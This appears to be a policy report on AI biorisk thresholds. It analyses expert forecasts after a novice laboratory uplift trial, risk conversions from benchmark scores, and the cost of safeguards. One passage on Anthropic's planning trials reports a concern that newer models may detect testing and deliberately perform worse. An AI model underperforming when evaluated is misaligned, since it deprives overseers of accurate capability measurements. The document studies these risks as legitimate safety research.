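Parry and colleagues identified the 15 respondents who were most accurate on 12 questions whose answers the researchers already knew. None of the 15 was a virologist. Their median estimate was 0.18%, somewhat below everyone else's, but the middle half of their estimates still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than 70-fold difference. If the overall spread came mostly from different views about novices' skill, these 15, who judged the trial well, should have been closer together. The group is small and, as Parry and colleagues say, the cut-off of 15 is arbitrary, but it seems that people can agree fairly well about what happens in the laboratory and still disagree enormously about the danger. The rest of the disagreement is presumably about other things, such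 as how many people would try and whether they could get materials without being noticed.

Of the original 77 people, 65 took the second survey. After learning the results, 26 of them lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 most accurate people, six lowered their estimate, eight left it unchanged and one raised it.

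The direction of the change is clearer than its size. If the 35 people who changed their forecasts had been equally likely to raise or lower them, at least 26 would have lowered them only about 3 times in 1,000. This assumes that they decided independently, which is not quite true. But a drop of 0.1 percentage points is close to the precision of the survey, and changing who is counted moved the median by as much as the trial did. One of the institute's charts gives 0.2% where the text gives 0.3% because, according to a footnote, one figure covers all 77 people and the other covers the 65 who answered twice.

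The range of estimates also became notably narrower, which is rare evidence of experts converging on a question about AI and biology. This would be encouraging if the trial had caused it, but respondents also saw one another's forecasts. Someone who had said 1% and then learned that most people were well below that might lower their estimate without having learned anything about laboratories. Parry and colleagues credit both the trial results and the other forecasts, but they can't separate the two effects because they didn't show half the panel only the trial results. The range might also have narrowed because 12 people dropped out, if their views were unusually extreme.

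Forecasters can give the same estimate and still disagree about the bottleneck. Two people might both say 0.2%, one believing that novices can't do the laboratory work and the other that hardly any of them want to.

### What a fivefold uplift would mean

Parry and colleagues also asked people to imagine the trial repeated in 2026 with newer models, and to estimate the outbreak risk under different results. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did while the control group stayed at 5%, and 1.3% if 50% did. A fivefold uplift in the laboratory therefore roughly doubled the median estimate.

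It may seem odd that the risk rises so much less than the success rate. The three estimates lie close to a straight line, on which each extra percentage point of success adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk:

risk ≈ 0.2% + 0.02 × success rate

At a success rate of 5%, the line gives 0.2% + 0.1% = 0.3%. At 25%, it gives 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. The first term stays at 0.2%, while the second rises fivefold with the success rate. At 50%, the line gives 1.2%, slightly below the 1.3% that people estimated.

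A line fitted to the three medians suggests that about two-thirds of the risk in the low-uplift case would come from laboratory accidents, state programmes and people who already have the skills, rather than from novices. This is a crude estimate, and the forecasters never gave such a breakdown, but it is consistent with the wording of the question, which includes all these causes.

The conditional estimates also shouldn't be read as the effect of laboratory uplift alone. Models that had raised novices' success to 25% would presumably be better at planning too, and they would have until 2028 to improve further. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 0.7% could reflect these expectations.

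### Why a surprising result changed so little

The trial's surprising results did change the forecasters' minds about novices' skill. Most thought that success in the trial's tasks was closely correlated with the ability to make a disease-causing virus from start to finish. Their forecasts for novices attempting that longer project fell, but most of that drop did not carry over to their forecasts of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people.

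The constant part of the line explains some of this. If accidents and trained people contribute a 0.2% risk, then even proof that no novice could succeed would only lower the estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. A quarter of the panel had also started at 0.005% or below. Those people must have thought that something else made an outbreak extremely unlikely, so evidence that novices would fail gave them little reason to change their estimates.

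But this explanation can't be complete, because it doesn't fit the panel's estimates before the results. The median forecaster expected 27% of novices with AI to succeed. At that rate, the line would put the risk at about 0.7%, and the results should have more than halved it. But the panel started at 0.3%. Medians from separate questions need not fit together, since a different person may be in the middle each time. Hypothetical questions also probably make people take a trial more seriously than they otherwise would. People asked what they would think if success reached 5%, then 25%, then 50% can see that their answers are supposed to go up, whereas nearly half the panel didn't change their estimates when a real result arrived.

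The forecasters' other answers suggest that doubts about applying a trial of 2025 models to 2028 played a small part in their forecasts, though such doubts would be sensible. After seeing the results, the median forecaster expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Even the 2030 figure was lower than what the panel had originally expected for mid-2025.

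After guessing too high on a laboratory trial, the panel may have overcorrected. Newer models avoid some of the mistakes older models made on the cloning task, and, as Parry and colleagues point out, forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks.

### The earlier conversion from benchmark scores

Attempts to turn test results into risk estimates are rare and depend heavily on judgment. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calls a direct mapping from capability to risk infeasible because the links between them are too complex. Instead, it asks experts for estimates at several capability levels and compares this approach with practice in the nuclear power industry.

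The Forecasting Research Institute had run a similar study before the trial. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology or biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Participants estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people, and how 13 possible AI capabilities would change that risk. The median expert's initial estimate was 0.3%, the same as in the later study. It rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

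*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median survey respondent thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a virology troubleshooting test until after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 and found that it already did.

Righetti's model of lone attackers provides a third conversion. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed it and supplied estimates of their own.

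| Source | What forecasters assumed | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parry and colleagues | Success with AI in the trial is 25%, not 5% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.3 |
| Parry and colleagues | Success with AI in the trial is 50%, not 5% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.3 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI matches top virologists on a written test | 0.3% | 1.5% | 5 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI enables half of non-experts to make a living virus | 0.3% | 1.25% | 4.2 |
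| Righetti | Laboratory success among STEM graduates rises by 10 points, and AI helps with planning | 0.15% | 1.0% | 6.7 |
| Righetti's reviewers | The same | 0.1% | 0.6% | 6 |

The two estimates for half of novices or non-experts succeeding are 1.3% and 1.25%. This agreement is mildly reassuring about conversions that start from laboratory success, although the trial's tasks were simpler.

The conversion from the written test fits much less well. Participants in Active Site's trial could use o3, the model that had matched the virologists on that test. Forecasters in the 2025 survey gave a risk of 1.5% for that capability. In the later study, forecasters gave a risk of 0.3% for the 5% success rate that people achieved with o3 and similar models. The estimated risk from the same generation of models therefore differs by a factor of five, depending on whether the forecaster starts from the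 written test or from the laboratory.

The later panel's estimates also didn't match what the earlier conversion would predict. The panel gave its first estimates at least four months after o3 had matched the virologists, and its median was still 0.3%, even though its definition of an outbreak was slightly broader. The panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known about o3's score. More likely, the 2025 experts had taken matching a top team as a sign of the much more advanced AI they expected in the 2030s. The achievement probably seemed less important once an ordinary product had done it and nothing terrible had followed. Passing a written test also raised the experts' risk estimates more than enabling half of all non-experts to make a virus did, which is a little suspicious. Several other capabilities in the survey got similar estimates, so people may have been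 giving much the same answer to any question about impressive AI.

Righetti's ratios are higher than the ratio for a fivefold uplift in the trial, partly because he assumes AI helps with planning as well as laboratory work. He also counts only deliberate attacks by individuals or very small groups, so his starting figure excludes accidents and state programmes. Subtracting the constant 0.2% from the trial-based estimates leaves a fivefold rise, from 0.1% to 0.5%, close to the sixfold rise his reviewers expected. The two studies may therefore disagree mostly about which outbreaks to count. The uncertainty within each study is much larger than the difference between them. His reviewers' 90% range for the risk with AI ran from 0.1% to 3.3%.

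All these conversions also depend on what other protective measures are in place. In the 2025 survey, experts lowered their estimate from 1.25% to 0.4% if governments required DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers, and if developers kept model weights private and protected the models against attempts to bypass their safeguards. That would remove about nine-tenths of the increase.

Events are unlikely to show soon which estimate was best. A 2028 without a large outbreak would be almost as likely if the risk were 1.5% as if it were 0.3%. The forecasts about novices are much easier to check, because a repeat of the trial with 2026 models would show whether 7% was too low.

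## Can a fixed threshold be justified while experts disagree?

People who accept the same laboratory result can still give very different estimates of the risk of an outbreak. It is tempting to conclude that developers shouldn't fix a threshold at all until the experts agree. As an argument, it goes like this:

1. A developer can justify a threshold only if crossing it marks a known rise in risk.
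2. The size of that rise depends on which bottleneck stops most attackers.
3. Experts disagree about the bottleneck, and the evidence doesn't settle the matter.
4. So developers can't justify any fixed value.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) come close to concluding that a fixed threshold can't be justified while experts disagree. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they tried to derive minimum thresholds that all companies could share, but judged the evidence on biology too thin to support one. However, they attribute this mostly to missing measurements and expect better measurement to help.

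For the argument to work, "known" has to mean that the developer knows roughly how much the risk rises. If it means only that the risk rises at all, the second premise hardly matters, because help with any necessary step raises the risk a little.

### Does a threshold have to mark a known rise in risk?

Anthropic once defined its thresholds in a way that suggests the first premise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes the company as writing that reaching a threshold signals "a meaningful increase in the level of risk" if safeguards stay the same. Judging whether an increase is meaningful requires some idea of its size.

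People accept other limits without evidence that danger jumps just above them. A town sets a speed limit of 50 km/h because speed roughly tracks danger and the police can measure it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) makes a similar case for AI, calling a model's capabilities an imperfect proxy for risk but easier to evaluate than the risk itself.

However, the people who set speed limits have crash records and can lower the limit if too many people die. Anterola and colleagues point out that biology has no comparable records. Victims of cybercrime report their losses, so researchers can correct a bad estimate of cyber risk. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that experts can refine their estimates but can't check them against real cases.

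So a developer needs some reason to think the proxy tracks risk, and a rough estimate of how much. This is less than the first premise requires. Righetti has tried to provide both. His proposed threshold combines a 10-point gain in laboratory success among people with STEM bachelor's degrees, measured in a controlled trial, with attack plans that experts judge satisfactory. He estimates that crossing it would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, equivalent to about $100 billion, which would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

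Righetti is very unsure of his figures. His 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker runs from 0.02% to 1.4% before the threshold and from 0.15% to 13% after it. The ranges overlap, but the rise is probably less uncertain than the ranges suggest, because some of the same unknowns affect both. For example, if an attack were half as likely to grow into an epidemic as he assumes, both estimates would halve and the ratio between them would stay the same.

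His threshold shows that someone can give reasons for a fixed value while admitting great uncertainty. Whether those reasons are good enough depends partly on how much the estimate would change if he were wrong about the bottleneck.

### Two invented cases

Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the attacker has information, skill and access, and that the chances multiply. All the numbers below are made up. In case A, information is the bottleneck, and in case B it is skill:

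| | Information | Skill | Access | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, without AI | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.25% |
| Case A, with AI | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5% |
| Case B, without AI | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.25% |
| Case B, with AI | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.25% |

AI raises success fourfold in case A and 1.8-fold in case B, so it would cross a twofold threshold only in case A. Yet AI informs a larger share of people in case B, where the share who lack the information falls from 50% to 10%, than in case A, where it falls from 95% to 80%.

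The gap is wider if only the weakest step counts. In case A, AI then raises the chance of success from 5% to 20%, which is still a fourfold rise. In case B, the chance is 5% with or without AI, so there is no uplift. Someone who says information is useless without skill is assuming something close to this.

The second premise therefore looks right. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, points out that nobody can ethically run a trial that follows people from their first question to a finished weapon. Such a trial would seem to get round the premise, because researchers could count the successes without knowing what had stopped everybody else. Real studies test only part of the process, so somebody has to make an assumption about the rest.

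A less obvious but stronger objection is that if the chances of completing each step multiply and AI helps with only one step, the uplift ratio for that step is also the ratio for the whole attempt. The chance of getting the information and the chance of overall success both rise fourfold in case A and 1.8-fold in case B. A developer who tested only information would therefore get the right ratio in each case without measuring skill or access, or knowing which step is the bottleneck.

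This approach doesn't work for differences. AI adds 3.75 successes per 100 attempts in case A and 1 in case B, and both figures would shrink if fewer people had access. The approach also assumes that a written test measures the information an attacker would lack, and that the steps are separate from one another.

### Are the steps separate?

Olvera multiplies the chances of success at seven steps to show how unlikely an unskilled attacker is to complete them all. Anterola and colleagues note that such a product is exact, even if the steps aren't independent, if each chance applies to people who have already passed the earlier steps. But AI can change which people pass those earlier steps.

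In case A, the people who find the information by themselves are probably unusually resourceful, and half of them also have the skill. Suppose only a tenth of the extra people who get the information thanks to AI have the skill. The chance of success with AI is then (0.05 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.1) × 0.5 = 2%. Uplift falls from fourfold to 1.6-fold, which is lower than in case B. Anterola and colleagues address this by estimating each type of attacker separately, which helps to the extent that attackers of the same type are alike.

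AI may also help with more than one step. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI systems can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* suggests that AI could pass on undocumented tweaks and combine knowledge from different fields, but might do little for muscle memory. If AI also raised skill in case B from 0.05 to just 0.1, success would reach 4.5%, a 3.6-fold uplift. Skill would still be by far the weakest step, but the result would be close to case A's.

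*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein design model, draws a similar lesson from Sandberg and Nelson's work. It argues that making several steps easier effectively shortens the chain, so a tool can raise the risk even if it doesn't decide the outcome by itself.

There may also be more than one way past a step. If someone can try two independent routes, each with a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51% (1 − 0.7 × 0.7). Anterola and colleagues think some of the physical stages have more than one route, so counting only one underestimates the risk. They also think automation is weakening the physical barriers, and that developers should treat any reassurance from them as temporary.

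Finally, *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that more people might attempt misuse if AI makes it look achievable. If twice as many people tried, the expected number of successes would double even if AI didn't improve anyone's chances, and an uplift trial wouldn't detect this.

So the rise in risk does depend on assumptions that experts dispute, as the second premise requires. But identifying the bottleneck would settle less than the argument implies, because experts could agree that skill is the weakest step and still disagree about whether uplift is 1.8-fold or 3.6-fold.

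### How much do the experts need to agree?

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company's own staff debate the size of the biological risk from LLMs. It describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with a version of Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. It took this as a sign that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many people think, while stressing how small and simple the pilot was. A sceptic could instead emphasise that Claude hadn't helped.

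Experts may disagree partly because they imagine different attackers. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "AI bio is not one thing, and biorisk is not one thing".

Measurement is a further obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports experts' concerns that uncertain biological data, differences between environments and tacit knowledge make it hard to quantify uplift and set credible baselines. Active Site's *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* states that there is no consensus on how much novice uplift would be meaningful.

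Still, people can agree about a risk without agreeing on its cause. Two doctors can disagree about why a patient has a fever and both want to admit her. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom said that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will do so within two or three years. The forecasters Parry and colleagues surveyed also came closer to agreement after seeing the trial results and one another's answers.

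This agreement doesn't extend to the size of the risk. "Meaningfully" is about as vague as the "significantly" in Anthropic's lower threshold, and the survey result combines people who think AI raises the risk now with people who expect it to do so soon. The reviewers of Righetti's model gave a 90% range for the risk with AI in which the highest value was 33 times the lowest.

The third premise is therefore true, but it isn't enough to establish the argument's conclusion. A developer only needs evidence that rules out the possibilities that would change its decision, even if the dispute remains unsettled. If every plausible view implied an uplift between threefold and sixfold, a developer with a twofold threshold could ignore the dispute. Current evidence is good enough for some thresholds but not for most, depending on how the developer expresses them.

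### Why the yardstick matters

In Active Site's cell culture task, 55.3% of the control group succeeded. Even if everyone with AI had succeeded, the uplift would have been only 1.81-fold (100 / 55.3), so no model could have crossed a twofold threshold on this task.

The highest possible ratio is always one divided by the base rate. A twofold threshold can therefore work only if no more than half of the control group succeeds, and a fivefold threshold only if no more than a fifth does. The trial's tasks differ a lot in this respect:

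| Task | Base rate | Highest possible ratio | Success with AI needed for twofold uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 1.81 | Impossible |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 5.6 | 36% |
| Virus production | 12% | 8.3 | 24% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 15 | 13% |

A developer that wanted to stay below its threshold could exploit this by choosing an easy task. Measured uplift could also fall unintentionally if the success rate without AI rises. Suppose better online tutorials raise that rate from 5% to 10%, while success with AI stays at 20%. Uplift falls from fourfold to twofold, although people with AI are as capable as before.

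Fixing the baseline in a particular year avoids this problem. OpenAI's High threshold, as Anterola and colleagues quote it, compares a model with the tools available in 2021. Testing against that baseline would be awkward because researchers would have to keep the control group from using anything newer.

Other ways of expressing uplift have no such ceiling. If success at cell culture had risen from 55.3% to 90%, the odds of success would have grown more than sevenfold, but the number of successes only 1.6-fold. A developer that had promised to act on a "fivefold" increase would have crossed its threshold if it measured odds, but could not have crossed it by counting successes. The 13.5-percentage-point gain that the trial observed would exceed a 10-point threshold, even though the ratio was only 1.25.

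Whether the evidence can rule out a crossing also depends on the threshold's value. In its trial, Active Site estimated that uplift on a typical task was between 0.74-fold and 2.62-fold. A developer could use that result to rule out a crossing by mid-2025 models if its threshold for such tasks were fivefold, but not if it were twofold.

Anthropic's planning trials show how a fixed threshold can fail when a result is close to it. According to Anterola and colleagues, the company had preregistered twofold uplift as its threshold for these trials. Claude Opus 4 reached 1.82 and Opus 4.5 reached 1.97, both without published confidence intervals. With about ten people in each group, 1.97 is indistinguishable from 2. Anterola and colleagues add that newer models may detect that they are being tested and perform worse, which would make a score just below the threshold even less reassuring.

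A fixed value is still possible, but "twofold" or "10 points" is incomplete until the developer also specifies the task, the measure, the comparison group and how certain the result must be.

### Reasons to fix a value anyway

Developers have strong commercial reasons to release a model quickly. In his essay for METR, Righetti says that companies typically plan to release a model only days or a few weeks after they finish training it. If staff wait until then to decide which results would be alarming, they will be tempted to decide that their own model's results aren't. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* argues that committing to the margins in advance leaves much less room for motivated reasoning.

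A fixed value also lets outsiders check the decision. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough that different evaluators with the same resources would reach the same conclusion. Anterola and colleagues worry that if one company adopts a weak or unverifiable trigger, its competitors will feel pressure to do the same. A shared minimum would reduce that pressure.

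The threshold can serve all these purposes even if the number is somewhat arbitrary. A fixed voting age of 18 is better than letting officials decide on election day who seems mature enough, even though nothing special happens to people's judgment at 18. This is a good reason to fix a threshold even without knowing exactly how much the risk rises there, so it counts against the first premise.

How much a fixed threshold constrains a company depends on what happens when the company ignores it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that companies often define the scope of their own testing and that nothing requires them to act on what auditors find. Companies can also rewrite their policies, though if the threshold is public, outsiders can at least see when a company loosens it.

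Another defence is that a developer can set the threshold low enough to be cautious on every view. A threshold of 1.5-fold uplift on information would lead to safeguards in both invented cases. The safeguards would arrive in time if information is the bottleneck, but early if skill is. Early safeguards would waste some of the developer's money and inconvenience some biologists.

A low threshold protects people only if the test can detect the danger. A trial in which people do the laboratory work by hand could miss the danger from a model used mainly to instruct laboratory robots.

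In practice, a developer also cannot rule out very low values of uplift. With a base rate of 5%, reliably detecting a 1.2-fold uplift would take roughly 10,000 people in each group. Nobody will run that trial, so a developer with a threshold that low would always have to add safeguards. That may be a sensible policy, but the developer should then say that it always uses safeguards instead of presenting them as a response to a test.

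The strongest objection to the argument as a whole is that a developer without a threshold still has to choose safeguards for the models it releases. If it keeps the ordinary ones until experts agree, it is in effect betting that the uplift is tolerable, and if it keeps strict ones, it is betting that the uplift isn't. Disagreement about the bottleneck makes both bets just as hard to justify as a fixed threshold, so it can't be a reason to prefer either bet to a threshold.

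The argument from expert disagreement does defeat the claim that a threshold marks the point where a model becomes dangerous, because nobody knows where that point is. But a developer that presents its threshold as a rule for making decisions under uncertainty only has to show that the rule is better than the alternatives, which depends largely on how harmful the possible mistakes would be.

### The cost of false alarms

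Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* describes new filters for Claude Opus 4 that were meant to block only a narrow range of content. But the filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power, and the company admitted they might occasionally block legitimate questions. It also said it might remove or adjust the protections if it later concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. It acted early partly to practise before the protections became necessary.

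Even accurate filters can produce many false alarms, because attackers are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a million people ask a model about biology and ten of them are attackers. A filter that blocks 99% of attackers and 1% of everyone else would stop about ten attackers and 10,000 other people. If a better design blocked only 0.1% of everyone else, the filter would stop about 1,000 other people. Improving the filter could therefore help researchers as much as raising the threshold.

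Telling the two groups apart is difficult even for people who investigate individual cases. Bettelheim and Owens report that in September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. Two involved researchers who wanted help with experiments on dangerous viruses. The company said intent is hard to determine, particularly when sophisticated users hide their motives. It didn't regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat. It wants to use information about accounts and institutions to verify that users are legitimate.

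A developer could roughly weigh these costs without settling the dispute about bottlenecks. Suppose it gives Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra expected deaths a year a 5% chance of being right, and otherwise expects no increase. Suppose also that its safeguards would prevent only a tenth of the harm, because attackers could switch to another company's model. The safeguards would still save an expected 60 lives a year (12,000 × 0.05 × 0.1), worth about $500 million at Righetti's conversion rate. They would be worthwhile if they cost less than that a year, including the value of the research they delay.

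The 5% and the tenth are invented, and someone who gives the estimate only a 0.1% chance of being right would get about $10 million. A company that would lose more than that in sales or useful research would then be right to wait. The value of the delayed research is easy to underestimate, because it could also save lives. The disagreement between experts therefore still matters, because it changes the probability, but a developer can act on a probability well before anyone proves who is right about the bottleneck.

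### Separate triggers for separate steps

A developer could set a trigger for each step instead of relying on one number for the whole process. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping the existing thresholds as red lines and adding lower warning levels tied to particular bottlenecks. The triggers would use data a company can collect, such as how long people take to finish a task in an uplift trial or how much human correction the model needs.

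These levels are meant to correct the bias towards finding that a model has not crossed the threshold. A company needs evidence about nearly the whole process to find that a model has crossed it, but one missing or uncertain step is enough to find that it hasn't. If each step had its own trigger, progress on that step would require more protection by default, and a company that disagreed would have to explain why.

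This approach lets people who disagree about the bottleneck each have their own trigger, but it would also cause more false alarms. If skill is the bottleneck, a model might cross the trigger for information years before it could do much harm. The developer could make false alarms less disruptive by starting with mild measures, such as closer monitoring, and saving the strictest filters for models that cross several triggers.

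Anterola and colleagues sketch a less neutral trigger. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage, and a computer would combine the estimates many times to produce a range of possible uplift ratios. The trigger would fire if the ratio at the 90th percentile exceeded a value chosen in advance. If that value were twofold, for example, a more than 10% chance that uplift exceeds twofold would be enough.

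However, Anterola and colleagues would also require the uplift to be concentrated in stages where the barriers are now physical or depend on hands-on skill. They add this condition because models already do so well on tests of information that the trigger might otherwise fire on gains that make little difference to an attack. If case A were true, the condition would be a serious mistake, because all of the fourfold uplift there comes from information and the trigger wouldn't fire. Developers can't apply the condition yet, because nobody has collected the estimates for the later stages.

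### Righetti's proposals

In his METR essay, Righetti separates the decision about when a company should start developing safeguards from the decision about when those safeguards have to work reliably. A single threshold tends to merge the two. He thinks recent filters for dangerous biological content probably took teams of engineers months to build. A company that waited for a trial to show danger would have to delay its next release or rush out safeguards it had hardly tested.

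He therefore wants companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed. Early use would give companies time to test the safeguards under pressure, listen to customers' complaints and reduce wrongful refusals of scientific questions before they have to rely on the safeguards. This weakens the conflict between precaution and research. He also wants companies to decide in advance which results would make the safeguards necessary, so he still favours thresholds.

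For the second decision, Righetti would combine benchmark tests of each new model with his proposed twice-yearly trials, which would become more frequent later. When models scored worse than experts, benchmarks were enough for a clear "no". Models now beat experts on most benchmarks, so he thinks that benchmarks alone are no longer enough. Companies could pool money for the trials, or government AI safety institutes could run them. If policymakers needed constant evidence for a while, researchers could keep recruiting participants and give each new group the latest models.

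Righetti wants policymakers to consider other evidence alongside the trials, because the trials might underestimate what people can do with a model. He also asks researchers to publish their methods and record predictions beforehand.

Testing twice a year means a dangerous model could be on sale for several months before a trial detects the problem. Righetti thinks this may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten its safeguards afterwards. Under his risk model, if the yearly chance of an epidemic rose from 0.15% to 1.0%, six months without extra safeguards would add about 0.4 percentage points to the risk. He makes an exception for releases that a company can't reverse and for cases where the stakes are too high or the next trial is too far away.

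Active Site's researchers similarly want policy to adapt to new evidence instead of resting on one verdict about current models. But a threshold that can change at any time may not restrain a company that wants to launch a model. To reduce this risk, the company could promise to revise the threshold only on set dates, after each trial and before it has test results for its next model, and to publish its reasons. The threshold would then stay fixed when commercial pressure is greatest but could still change as experts learn more about the bottleneck.

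A developer that publishes a model's weights has to allow in advance for better tools, more practised users and easier access to laboratories. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for releasing weights than for offering the same model through a service the developer controls.
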